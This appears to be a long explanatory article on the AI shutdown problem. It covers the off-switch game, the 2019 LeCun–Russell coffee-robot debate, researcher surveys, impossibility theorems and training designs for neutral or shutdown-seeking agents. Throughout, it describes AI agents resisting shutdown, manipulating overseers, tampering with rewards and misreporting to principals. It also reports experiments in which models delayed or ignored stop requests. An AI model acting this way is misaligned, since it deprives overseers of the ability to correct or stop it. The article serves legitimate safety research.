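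Researchers now usually call the general framework an assistance game. It covers any situation, including one that lasts for many steps, in which an AI system tries to maximise a person's payoff without being sure what that payoff is. As Garber and colleagues report, Rohin Shah and others argued in 2020 that assistance games are better than methods that first learn a reward and then pursue it. In an assistance game, the same agent learns and acts, so it can ask a question when the answer would change what it does next.

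### What would have to be true of present systems

Developers don't train today's language models by having them play assistance games. They commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, engineers fit a reward model to their choices, and training adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. The reward model typically gives each answer a single score rather than a range of possible scores. Even if it gave a range, training on the average would produce the same behaviour, unless the language model could act during training to learn more about the true score.

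For the off-switch game to describe such a system, several things would have to hold:

- The system would have to choose its actions by their expected value to people, taking into account different possibilities about what people want.
- What people really want would have to be one of those possibilities, and the system would have to give it a reasonable probability.
- The system would have to treat an order to stop as evidence about what people want, not just as an obstacle or an instruction.
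- Its operators would have to make few mistakes compared with the system's own uncertainty.
- Consulting them would have to be cheap, and the system would need to have no better source of information.

It is hard to say whether the first condition holds even roughly. A language model can write sensibly about what a user might want, but this doesn't show that its actions depend on weighing those possibilities. The condition about better sources looks doubtful for a model that has already learned a lot about human preferences from its training text.

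In the preprint *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) distinguishes agents that are uncertain about their objective from agents that treat it as settled. He accepts that uncertain agents will defer under conditions like those of the off-switch game. For an agent with a settled objective, he argues, people's power to overrule it is only a risk to be reduced. A goal of promoting human welfare would keep the agent from killing anyone, but not from influencing the few people who control the switch. He says that researchers disagree about how common such agents are. His definition of "settled" also includes the agent's confidence in its own competence, which was not part of the original game. An agent that is certain what its owner wants may still have a reason to keep its switch working if it doubts its ability to do the job.

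AI agents sometimes ask for permission before deleting files, which looks much like waiting in the off-switch game. But the model may have learned this as a habit because human raters preferred it. Experimenters could try to distinguish these explanations by varying the agent's confidence and how often its operator has been wrong. An agent that fits the game should ask less often as its confidence rises, and should be more willing to continue after a stop order from an operator with a poor record. A habit of obedience need not change with either factor. The habit might be safer, since an operator with a poor record may still be right when stopping the agent matters most.

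## How did other AI researchers receive the argument?

Research on off-switches first reached a wide audience in June 2016, when newspapers reported that Google was building a "big red button" to stop dangerous AI. The reports were about Orseau and Armstrong's paper "Safely Interruptible Agents", and many described the button itself, which Orseau and Armstrong had assumed already existed. AI researchers have instead argued mostly about whether a machine would have any reason to resist shutdown, and whether people could stop it if it did.

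### The "big red button"

The phrase "the big red button" came from Orseau and Armstrong, who wrote in their abstract that an operator might now and then need to press it to end a harmful sequence of actions. Business Insider quoted their sentence in an article that is almost the same as the World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016).

Some outlets presented the button as the invention. Popular Science's *Google Considers Making A “Big Red Button” To Stop Dangerous A.I* described a study of how to stop an AI that had gone rogue. ITPro's *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful* went further and said the button was an attempt to stop any AI from becoming intelligent enough to rule over people. The paper does not limit how intelligent an agent can become, and one of its theorems is about an ideal agent that no real computer could run.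 Newsweek wrote that the framework would prevent advanced machines from ignoring commands to turn off, but Orseau and Armstrong's agent is designed to ignore some of those commands while it is learning.

Other articles were better than their headlines. The Christian Science Monitor's *How to stop robots from taking over?* (2016) said that "we'll need an AI kill switch", but explained that the aim was to keep machines from learning to override people. The World Economic Forum's *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) quoted the paper's aim, an agent that doesn't learn to prevent or seek interruption. TechRadar's *Don't panic* joked about a robot army marching on the world's capitals, then correctly added that AI systems shouldn't even want to disable the button.

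The announcement from the Future of Humanity Institute (2016), where Armstrong worked, was much more modest. It described a way to interrupt learning agents repeatedly without teaching them to avoid the interruptions. One example was a Mars rover trained on Earth, where engineers can switch it off and carry it back whenever it strays out of bounds. Nobody will be able to do that on Mars, so the rover shouldn't learn to expect it.

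The following year, El Mhamdi and colleagues cited stories in Business Insider, Newsweek and Wired and called their "big red button" description misleading because "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge." They thought the hard part was training an agent so that it doesn't learn to avoid deactivation. They were right that a kill switch is easy to install on the kind of agent in the paper, a single robot with an operator nearby, but a switch for an AI service that runs on many rented servers takes more engineering.

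People who already followed AI safety research had a different complaint. When Armstrong announced the paper online, one reader imagined an AI that escapes, reads the paper, and kills everyone in case they have installed an off-switch it doesn't know about. Even without knowing how its own switch worked, the AI could guess what kinds its makers might have chosen and guard against as many as possible. Another reader answered that an AI willing to kill everyone on a suspicion badly needs an off-switch. The first reader replied that this assumes off-switches help, and that such an AI needs other safety mechanisms first.

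The theorem doesn't cover an agent that reasons about its own design. The objector was right to point out this gap, but it isn't a mistake in the proof.

### The power cord

On June 30, 2015, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, held a debate on whether superintelligent computers were a threat to humanity. The panelists were Russell, Soares, the AI researchers Manuela Veloso and Ronald Arkin, and ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson (Krakovna, 2015). InsideSources reported that most of the panel was optimistic. But according to ITIF (2015), Russell said that it would be difficult to build human values into machines, partly because people don't agree on those values, and Atkinson agreed that work on safety precautions should already be happening.

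In FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, Soares said that thousands of person-years and billions of dollars went every year into making machines more capable, but very little time went into making them conform to humanity's goals. He also said that the call to action was not "Stop doing AI." His position has since hardened. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

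In a 2016 *Wired* interview with President Barack Obama, Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, suggested that people could watch for the breakthroughs general AI would require. Obama joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord and yank it out of the wall at the right moment.

Obama was joking about pulling the power cord, but many people seriously hold the same view, and researchers had already published replies to it. Wiener's argument about speed and Bostrom's treacherous turn are both reasons to doubt that the person holding the cord would know when to pull it, though pulling it would work. Obama's advice is good for a machine that runs in one room and can't hide what it is doing.

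### The robot that fetches coffee

The fullest public argument over the shutdown problem took place on Facebook in 2019. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, and Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, had just published "Don't fear the Terminator", an opinion piece in *Scientific American*. They argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Russell objected, and other researchers joined in. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread.

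Russell and LeCun had argued about this before. LeCun had told the BBC that nobody would build robots with human drives such as self-preservation. Russell replied in *Vanity Fair* that a robot told to fetch the coffee needs no such drive to protect itself, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

On Facebook, Russell turned this into a small decision problem. A robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. A person may switch it off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the person switches the robot off with probability p, leaving the person alone is worth 1 − p to the robot and pressing the button is worth 1. The best policy is therefore to press the button, however small p is. He said that LeCun's side could not answer this point because it was "a simple mathematical observation."

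Zador answered that killing people carries its own risks. Other people might retaliate, or might have built robots to protect themselves. If r is the chance that the robot gets stopped as a result, pressing the button is worth only 1 − r, so the robot presses only when r is smaller than p. With a 1% chance that the person acts and a 20% chance that the robot gets stopped, the robot does much better to leave her alone. Zador compared Russell's solution to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not a likely choice.

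Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem. Russell had claimed only that the robot in his original problem would attack without any emotion or urge to dominate. Zador's objection doesn't refute that claim, because the robot in the revised version has no emotions either. It spares the person because attacking is too risky, and the risk would be different for a more capable robot that could avoid retaliation. Zador had also suggested that an all-powerful robot needn't kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off-switch. This didn't reassure Russell, because a robot that nobody can switch off was one of the things he was trying to prevent.

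LeCun's own objections were mostly about engineering. His first was that the robot loses its reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, so people can switch it off then. Yudkowsky had made the same exception in 2001 for an agent that has finished its task. LeCun's objection is sound, but people usually want to stop a robot while it is still doing something wrong. The objection also doesn't apply to open-ended goals. Elliot Olds, the commenter who started the exchange, had given the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, a task it would never finish.

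Yann LeCun thought it would be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, such as a penalty for harming people. He compared this to building cars without brakes. Francesca Rossi agreed that nobody would design a robot to fetch coffee without teaching it that coffee isn't worth a human life. Richard Mallah replied that there are too many such caveats to list, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they get it right.

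Russell replied that people build machines with the wrong objectives all the time, and he used LeCun's employer, Facebook, as his example. LeCun had written that Facebook stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell argued that it must have stopped because it had been using the wrong objective, in a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found this unremarkable, since the company had noticed the bad effects and fixed them.

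The Facebook case partly supports both of them. It shows that competent engineers do give powerful systems bad objectives, something LeCun had called stupid. It also shows people correcting a bad objective, but in software that had no way to resist. The comparison with car brakes has the same weakness, because a robot with a badly chosen objective might achieve it better by disabling its off-switch, and a car has no such incentive to disable its brakes.

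LeCun agreed that designers can't predict every consequence of an objective, so people must be able to update it. He added that this should be easier with machines than with people, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly. He said the disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system whose bad objective is "(somehow) un-modifiable". Yudkowsky had tried to explain in 2001 how this could happen, arguing that an AI might protect its goals from its own programmers.

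Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun the year before, raised a version of this problem. He thought future AI systems might be clever enough to foil people's attempts to set safe objectives. LeCun answered that people could then build equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives. He likened this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fakes, such as fake images, and a second, the discriminator, learns to detect them. Bengio pointed out that a fixed discriminator makes a poor objective, because the first network settles on producing one kind of fake. An AI trained to satisfy an artificial judge might similarly learn to exploit the judge's blind spots.

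LeCun also thought that people could physically destroy a rogue machine, just as a virus with no intelligence can kill a human. This was the closest he came to "just unplug it", and it has the same limit as Obama's power cord, because somebody must first realise that the machine needs destroying. Nobody took up the point. LeCun also proposed building specialised machines to neutralise dangerous ones, and claimed that a specialist would always beat a generalist with similar computing power. Russell compared a similar idea of Zador's to the thinking of the National Rifle Association. Bengio took Russell to mean that armed guardian robots could have misaligned goals too. LeCun replied that they would be more like police, with authority only over other AI systems.

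LeCun wrote in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because developers trained their systems in advance and the systems then did their task without regard to the objective. That was reasonable at the time, but it is much harder to maintain after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. Russell had answered LeCun that nobody needs to know how future systems will work to see that a fixed, wrong objective gets more dangerous as they improve.

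Bengio summarized the disagreement by saying that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. This probably oversimplifies Russell's position, since he didn't think the chance was anywhere near that high under current methods. But it explains why researchers could agree that the robot's calculation was correct and still disagree about whether to worry.

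### Mitchell's objection, and where the speakers stand now

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote about Russell's *Human Compatible* in *The New York Times* in 2019. She doubted that a machine could surpass people in general intelligence and still lack the common sense to see what they meant by an instruction. By that reasoning, a robot able to outwit a household would also understand that nobody wants coffee if someone has to die for it.

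The standard reply, based on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, is that a system can know what people want without aiming at it. The coffee robot could understand its owner perfectly and still get reward only for coffee. Mitchell doubts that a system's understanding can be separated so easily from its goals, and today's language models lend her some support, since they usually interpret instructions sensibly. But understanding an instruction doesn't guarantee obedience. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, some models kept working after confirming that a stop request was genuine.

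In 2023 Mitchell and LeCun debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark on whether AI posed an existential threat. Mitchell argued that such a threat was unlikely and that there was little evidence for it. She has continued to warn against reading human motives into what AI systems do.

Bengio has moved the furthest. In 2019 he tried to mediate, and thought it reasonable to expect that people would learn to handle misaligned goals. By 2025 he was leading a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that explains and predicts instead of acting. An article quoted in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reports that he said at a summit in Delhi in February 2026 that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals could give them dangerous drives. On this view, the best way to deal with the problem of a coffee robot that resists shutdown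 is to avoid giving machines goals such as fetching coffee.

LeCun still thinks that machines should have objectives and that engineers can build in safeguards. In 2025 he named submission to humans as one of the guardrails he would hardwire. That is close to what Soares and colleagues meant by corrigibility, although LeCun is much more confident that engineers can specify it. Russell still argues for machines that are uncertain about what people want, but he and his co-authors found limits to that approach in "The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game".

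### Interviews and surveys

Famous researchers' views may not be typical of their field. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, presented the shutdown argument to 97 AI researchers in interviews in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations.

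Gates asked researchers what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being "shut off or limited in pursuing their goals, and this is dangerous." To illustrate this, Gates described an AI chief executive whose plans fail when people shut it down. It needs their approval and they want only a one-page memo, so it gives them one that leaves things out.

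Of the 91 researchers who gave a usable answer, 55 (60%) called the argument valid at some point in the interview. This way of counting favours the argument, because it includes people who also called it invalid. Since 51 people called it invalid at some point, at least 15 must have said both. If the analysts had counted everyone who ever rejected the argument as a sceptic, at most 40 people (44%) would have counted as accepting it. The question also combines two claims, and somebody could easily accept that the incentive exists without finding it dangerous.

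The most common objections, which were much like LeCun's, were that designers wouldn't write an objective that created this incentive, or that people and other AI systems would keep watch. Researchers who had already heard of AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals that people intend, were more likely to accept the argument. Responses also differed between fields, but the groups were small. Seven of the 14 computer-vision researchers never accepted the argument, compared with one of the six who worked on near-term safety.

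Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of those invited from the two conferences agreed to take part, and thought this favoured sociable people who wanted to discuss their work, help, or earn the fee. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, so it probably didn't attract people who already had strong views on the subject. One person coded most of the answers, and nobody checked all of the coding. The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release, which changed many researchers' views of how fast AI was progressing.

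Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about the off-switch more directly. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Three of the statements bear on shutdown, and the last three columns give each group's average rating:

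| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |

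The groups differ most on whether people can always turn the machine off, and hardly at all on whether drives for self-preservation will emerge. A typical academic in this sample thinks advanced AI is slightly more likely than not to try to preserve itself, but is undecided about whether that would stop anyone from switching it off.

The figures for safety researchers do not support conclusions about safety researchers as a whole. All nine of their published averages are consistent with a group of seven people, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship programme in which Field ran the survey. If there were seven, at least five strongly disagreed that people can always turn AI off.

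The wording matters too. Someone who thinks an off-switch would nearly always work should still disagree that it "always" would. Omohundro argues from instrumental goals and doesn't claim that a drive to survive will emerge spontaneously.

Only 21% of respondents said they knew that argument, "instrumental convergence", well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Respondents who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, were less likely to agree that we can always turn AI off (15%, compared with 41% of the rest).

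Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That could be true, but people who find the argument convincing are also more likely to read about it. In the survey, each respondent read one of four short passages, one of them by Russell, and then rated the statements again. Their opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't suggest that sceptics only need to hear the argument.

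Opinions about the off-switch were also correlated with opinions about AI in general. The off-switch statement averaged 3.4 among people who wanted artificial general intelligence soon and 1.8 among people who wanted nobody ever to build it. Field based the nine statements on objections that a language model had extracted from 42 interviews by Gates, so the two studies cover some of the same questions, though with largely different respondents.

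The largest surveys didn't include a question about shutdown. AI Impacts, a research group, showed AI researchers a summary of an argument by Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." It then asked them whether this was an important problem, how valuable it was to work on, and how hard it was. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that 41% called it very important and another 13% placed it among the most important problems in the field. A researcher could give either answer and still believe that people would simply switch off a system that had been given the wrong goal.

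Researchers have come to see the wider problem as harder, according to the AI Impacts figures. In an earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 33% rated it harder or much harder than other problems in AI, compared with 57% in the later one. In the earlier survey, 63% also thought it less valuable to work on than other problems, and respondents to the later survey still did not generally think it more valuable.

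Critics have questioned whom these surveys represent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints that the surveys had few respondents and that AI Impacts has links to effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk from AI seriously. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered that her colleagues hold varied views and that she has written one of the best pieces against the idea that AI will cause human extinction. Her team also tried to recruit more respondents for the later survey.

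Researchers appear divided, with neither side in a clear majority once the counting rules and small samples are taken into account. Both studies that asked about shutdown came before the widely reported experiments of 2025 and 2026, in which language models sometimes failed to stop. Those experiments may have shifted opinion in either direction.

### From workshops to philosophy and law

The research has spread well beyond the few people who started it. "Corrigibility" began as a workshop paper. A year later, "Safely Interruptible Agents" appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and in 2017 "The Off-Switch Game" appeared at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. These are general AI conferences, where a paper has to interest reviewers who may not care about existential risk. Orseau and Armstrong's "Safely Interruptible Agents" could interest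 them because its result is also about reinforcement learning.

Many philosophers joined the debate later. In 2024 Thornley presented the shutdown problem as a puzzle for decision theorists, and a year later Neth criticised the off-switch game. Thorstad cites several other recent papers by philosophers that dispute the argument from instrumental goals, and one that questions whether it makes sense to describe artificial agents as maximising goals. Computer scientists had mostly accepted that description and asked what followed from it. Legal scholars such as Perez now ask who must be able to stop an AI system. Legislators have begun to write shutdown requirements into bills, and researchers have disagreed about those too.

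As the literature grew, researchers began using the same results for different purposes. Thorstad separates a "risk strand", which uses the shutdown problem to argue that AI threatens human existence, from an "alignment strand", which looks for designs that shut down properly. He places Russell's *Human Compatible* in the risk strand and the Berkeley group's papers on learning what people want in the alignment strand, so Russell's work appears in both.

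Thorstad thinks that the risk strand needs a narrower claim than it usually defends. It must show that an agent would resist shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, which he calls the catastrophic shutdown problem. An agent that finishes a set of maths problems after an order to stop has failed to shut down, but that is little evidence that it would also resist when everyone's life was at stake. A catastrophe would make many goals much harder to achieve. A robot that earns a point for every cup of coffee it sells, for example, would stop earning points if all its customers died.

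He also drops the requirement that an agent not try to cause its own shutdown. He sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging people to stop it if it is about to do enormous harm. That makes sense for catastrophes, but anyone designing a machine for ordinary use would still want the requirement.

Defenders of the risk strand can reply that an agent may not know it is heading for a catastrophe, or may not believe the people who tell it. It might then resist for the same mundane reasons it resists in ordinary cases. Thorstad accepts that this could happen, but asks for an argument that it is likely.

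The alignment strand depends much less on the answer. A warehouse owner who thinks talk of human extinction is nonsense still wants a robot that stops when told to and doesn't learn to avoid the places where people stop it. She would also want to know whether such a robot would still be good at its job, and Thorstad argues that some of the proposed designs would make it noticeably worse.

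## Can a competent agent be designed to accept shutdown?

Several theorems suggest that it is hard to design a competent agent that accepts shutdown. Each relies on an assumption about how the agent chooses or what it has learned, and some recent designs work by violating such an assumption.

### An agent with a preference

In a 2024 paper, Thornley considered an agent that can influence its own shutdown button. Suppose that going on is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 3. If it leaves the button alone, somebody presses it half the time. It can get in people's way, so that they manage to press the button only one time in ten. Or it can go for the button itself, which works nine times in ten. The options are worth

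Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5

Prevent the press: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3

Press the button: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7

The agent therefore tries to stop people from pressing the button. If shutdown were worth 12, the same options would be worth 11, 10.2 and 11.8, and the agent would press the button itself.

Soares and colleagues had found this pattern for agents with particular utility functions. Thornley's theorem needs only a preference. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press, and if it prefers what it expects after a press, it will reliably try to cause one. The proof uses six assumptions, which Thorstad sets out:

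- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
- It doesn't mind shifts of probability between prospects that it is indifferent between.
- It plans by predicting what it would choose later and working backwards.
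- It doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

The first five are roughly what many decision theorists expect of a competent agent, although philosophers have disputed several of them. The last one rules out the most obvious fix, which is giving the agent a dislike of tampering strong enough to outweigh the 2.8 points it gains by preventing the button press.

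Thornley thinks developers would struggle to reliably train agents to dislike resisting shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) points out that what counts as resisting depends partly on what people want. For example, an agent is resisting if it avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user.

A designer could instead look for an agent with no preference about shutdown, but other theorems imply that such agents are rare. As in Soares and colleagues' model, the smallest improvement in the agent's prospects would give it a preference. This result assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, which means roughly that if it has no preference between two options, making one slightly better will lead it to prefer that option.

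### Counting the goals that favour shutdown

Thornley's theorem doesn't establish how often an agent will prefer to stay on. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues approached this question by counting reward functions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes one of their environments, in which the agent first chooses whether to enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Each room has several states that the agent can move between, but after shutdown it has no further choices.

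A simplified case shows why most reward functions favour the rooms over shutdown. Suppose the agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can spend the rest of its time in any one of four states, one of which is shutdown. It will choose the state with the highest reward. Each state has the highest reward under equally many reward functions, so the agent chooses shutdown under only a quarter of them. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, it would choose shutdown under 1%.

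Turner and colleagues proved much more general versions, but these too depend on a symmetry between the options and concern agents that act optimally. Clark stresses that the theorem is about "most" reward functions, not about any particular agent. Developers don't choose reward functions at random, and they could easily choose one that favours shutdown when people ask for it.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to take training into account in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Their agent has learned a reward function that makes it behave perfectly in every situation it met in training. Many reward functions would do that, because they can differ in situations that never came up. The agent then reaches a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and no situation it can reach from there appeared in training.

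The proof works by swapping two rewards. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 12 once, while another state gives a reward of 1 at every step for as long as the agent stays there. With a discount factor of 0.9, and with the first reward arriving one step from now, shutting down is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 and staying on is worth 9, so the agent shuts down. If the rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 0.9 and staying on is worth 108. Training can't distinguish these two reward functions, because the agent never visited either state.

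The swap works less well in the other direction. If shutdown gives a reward of 5, the agent stays on before and after the swap, because a repeated reward counts for more than a single one. If four states offer repeated rewards, each reward function that favours shutdown has four counterparts that don't, so shutdown is the best choice under at most one reward function in five.

To turn that count into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar have to assume, roughly, that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training.

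### One reward for everything

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a different kind of impossibility result. It considers an agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward. The agent can turn itself off, after which it gets 0 forever. It can also tamper with its reward, replacing all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as anything it could otherwise get. Some states are catastrophic for people but still earn the agent a positive reward, because the designers specified the reward badly.

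Suppose the best normal reward is 1 per step, a catastrophic state gives 0.1 per step, and tampering raises every later reward to 2.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, shutting down is worth 0, staying in the catastrophic state is worth 1, and tampering is worth at least 18.9. Nayebi concludes that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements across environments like this.

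This result depends mostly on its assumptions. Shutdown is always the worst option because it gives no reward, while even a catastrophe gives some. A designer could reward the agent for shutting down when people ask, but would then have to set that reward correctly, which is the problem Soares and colleagues had already found.

### Preferences only between histories of the same length

Thornley gets around the theorems by giving up complete preferences. He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. In his example, a customer might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still choose at random when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though she would always take mint with chips over plain mint. Her preferences are incomplete, but they don't seem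 strange.

He proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, where a history is everything that happens to the agent until it shuts down. The agent might prefer more cleaning to less in a ten-hour history, but it would have no preference between any ten-hour history and any four-hour one, however much cleaning each contained.

Suppose that such an agent cares about paperclips and people want to shut it down. Resisting costs it one paperclip but makes a longer history much more likely:

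| | If shutdown follows step 1 | If shutdown follows step 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares its options separately for each possible length of history. It allows shutdown because doing so gives it more paperclips than resisting, whether the history is short or long. Thornley calls this property neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives up anything it values to make one length more likely than another.

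He gets from the preferences to neutrality by assuming that a competent agent won't give anything up to influence a choice it doesn't care about. For example, someone who likes all the flavours on a prize wheel equally wouldn't bribe the ice-cream seller to bias the spin.

Thornley argues that the agent would not choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it, because a competent agent never treats any length as certain or impossible. Both options in the table leave some chance of each length, so the agent is not choosing between one length and another.

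Neutral agents can still plan ahead. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option is better in a short history and the second in a long one, so neutrality alone doesn't determine which it chooses. Thornley therefore has the agent add up the utilities for each possible length, without weighting them by how likely that length is. Investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests. It acts roughly like a person who saves for later even though she is certain she can't affect when she will die.

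He admits some exceptions. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button simply because that is the best site, so he suggests having several buttons. A harder case is an agent that treats its own survival as evidence of its power. If resisting and surviving would show that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips instead of 2, then resisting looks better in the long history, and neutrality no longer leads it to allow shutdown.

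Thornley replies that surviving after weak resistance would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would resist as weakly as possible. In his example, such resistance raises the agent's chance of surviving the first step from 10% to only 10.01%. The reply is ingenious but depends on the agent drawing exactly that inference.

A neutral agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley expects it to mostly make copies of itself, which would also be neutral. A neutral agent, like one with utility indifference, would have no reason to repair a broken button if the repair had any downside for it. Thornley aims for an agent that people can shut down, which is less than the full corrigibility that Soares and colleagues wanted.

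### Training for neutrality

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) ran the first test in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, training simple agents to move around a grid collecting coins. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training carried over to grids the agents had never seen.

In one grid, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it presses a button, which gives it one more step. It can reach a coin worth 2 without the extra step and a coin worth 4 with it. An ordinary agent learns to press the button every time. Cullen and colleagues wanted their agent to press it half the time and to collect the most valuable coin it could reach in either case.

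They did this by making the reward smaller when the agent repeats itself. The agent plays the same grid 32 times without remembering its earlier choices. For each coin, it gets

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coin and m is the most that the agent could collect in a history of the length it chose, so the coin worth 2 and the coin worth 4 can each count as 1. The constant λ is below 1, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of available lengths, and a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length.

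Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent chose the long history on its first two runs. On the third run, another long history multiplies its reward by 0.9, while a short one multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent would do best to alternate, but it can't remember its last choice, so it learns to choose at random. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policy under this reward chooses each length equally often and collects as much as it can in each.

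On the new grids, agents trained this way scored about 0.75 for neutrality, where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing two lengths equally often. The ordinary agents scored 0. The neutral agents also collected a larger share of the coins available in the length they chose, about 74% compared with 67% and 64% for ordinary agents using the same two learning algorithms. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting their training grids too closely.

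They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on text versions of the grid. It learned to choose almost evenly between the best short history and the best long one. They then offered it a chance to delay its shutdown by influencing a human overseer, though doing so would make the outcome worse at each length. Models with ordinary training took the offer 91% of the time, compared with 47% for models trained to be neutral about length.

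A fully neutral agent would never have taken it. The 47% rate looks more like the result of a model learning to choose at random, with equal odds, whenever a question mentions shutdown. A later version of the study, posted on LessWrong as *Towards shutdownable agents*, gives better evidence against that explanation. The average probability of paying to delay shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas random choice would have moved the Llama figure up towards 0.5.

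But the Llama model had also become reluctant to delay shutdown when doing so had no downside, or even gave it a better score for each length. It seems to have learned something closer to "don't interfere with shutdown" than to the principle its trainers intended. That may not be a bad mistake for safety. All of these tests use small models and short written puzzles, and the researchers say that larger models and more realistic tasks need to be tested next.

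### Agents with shutdown as their goal

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed almost the opposite design in *Shutdown-Seeking AI*. As Cullen and colleagues describe it, the agent's goal is to shut itself down, and useful work is a means to that end.

In 2016, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter described a mathematical agent that gets a negative reward at every step until it reaches a shutdown state, where the reward is zero. Such an agent doesn't resist shutdown, but *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that it isn't very useful, because it shuts down as soon as it can.

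The designers therefore have to keep the agent away from the switch until it has done its work. Suppose that the agent loses 1 point for each hour it runs, and that its owner will unlock the switch after 10 hours of cleaning. If the agent can break the lock in three hours, it will do so, because it then loses only 3 points instead of 10. That failure is mild, since the owner ends up with a dirty floor and a robot that has turned itself off. It would be worse if the quickest way to get switched off were to frighten somebody. Thornley's definition of the shutdown problem rules out agents that try to get themselves switched off.

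### Scoring actions as if the agent had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, changes how an agent with almost any goal scores its actions. The method applies to any update to the agent's goal, including shutdown, which counts as one kind of update.

The designers first give the agent a way to refuse updates without giving anything up, so it has no reason to sacrifice anything to avoid them by other means, such as disabling a button. They then give the agent a new goal of choosing the action with the highest immediate score. An action's score is how well the agent predicts it would do under the original goal if it took that action and refused all updates. The agent gets this score whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts.

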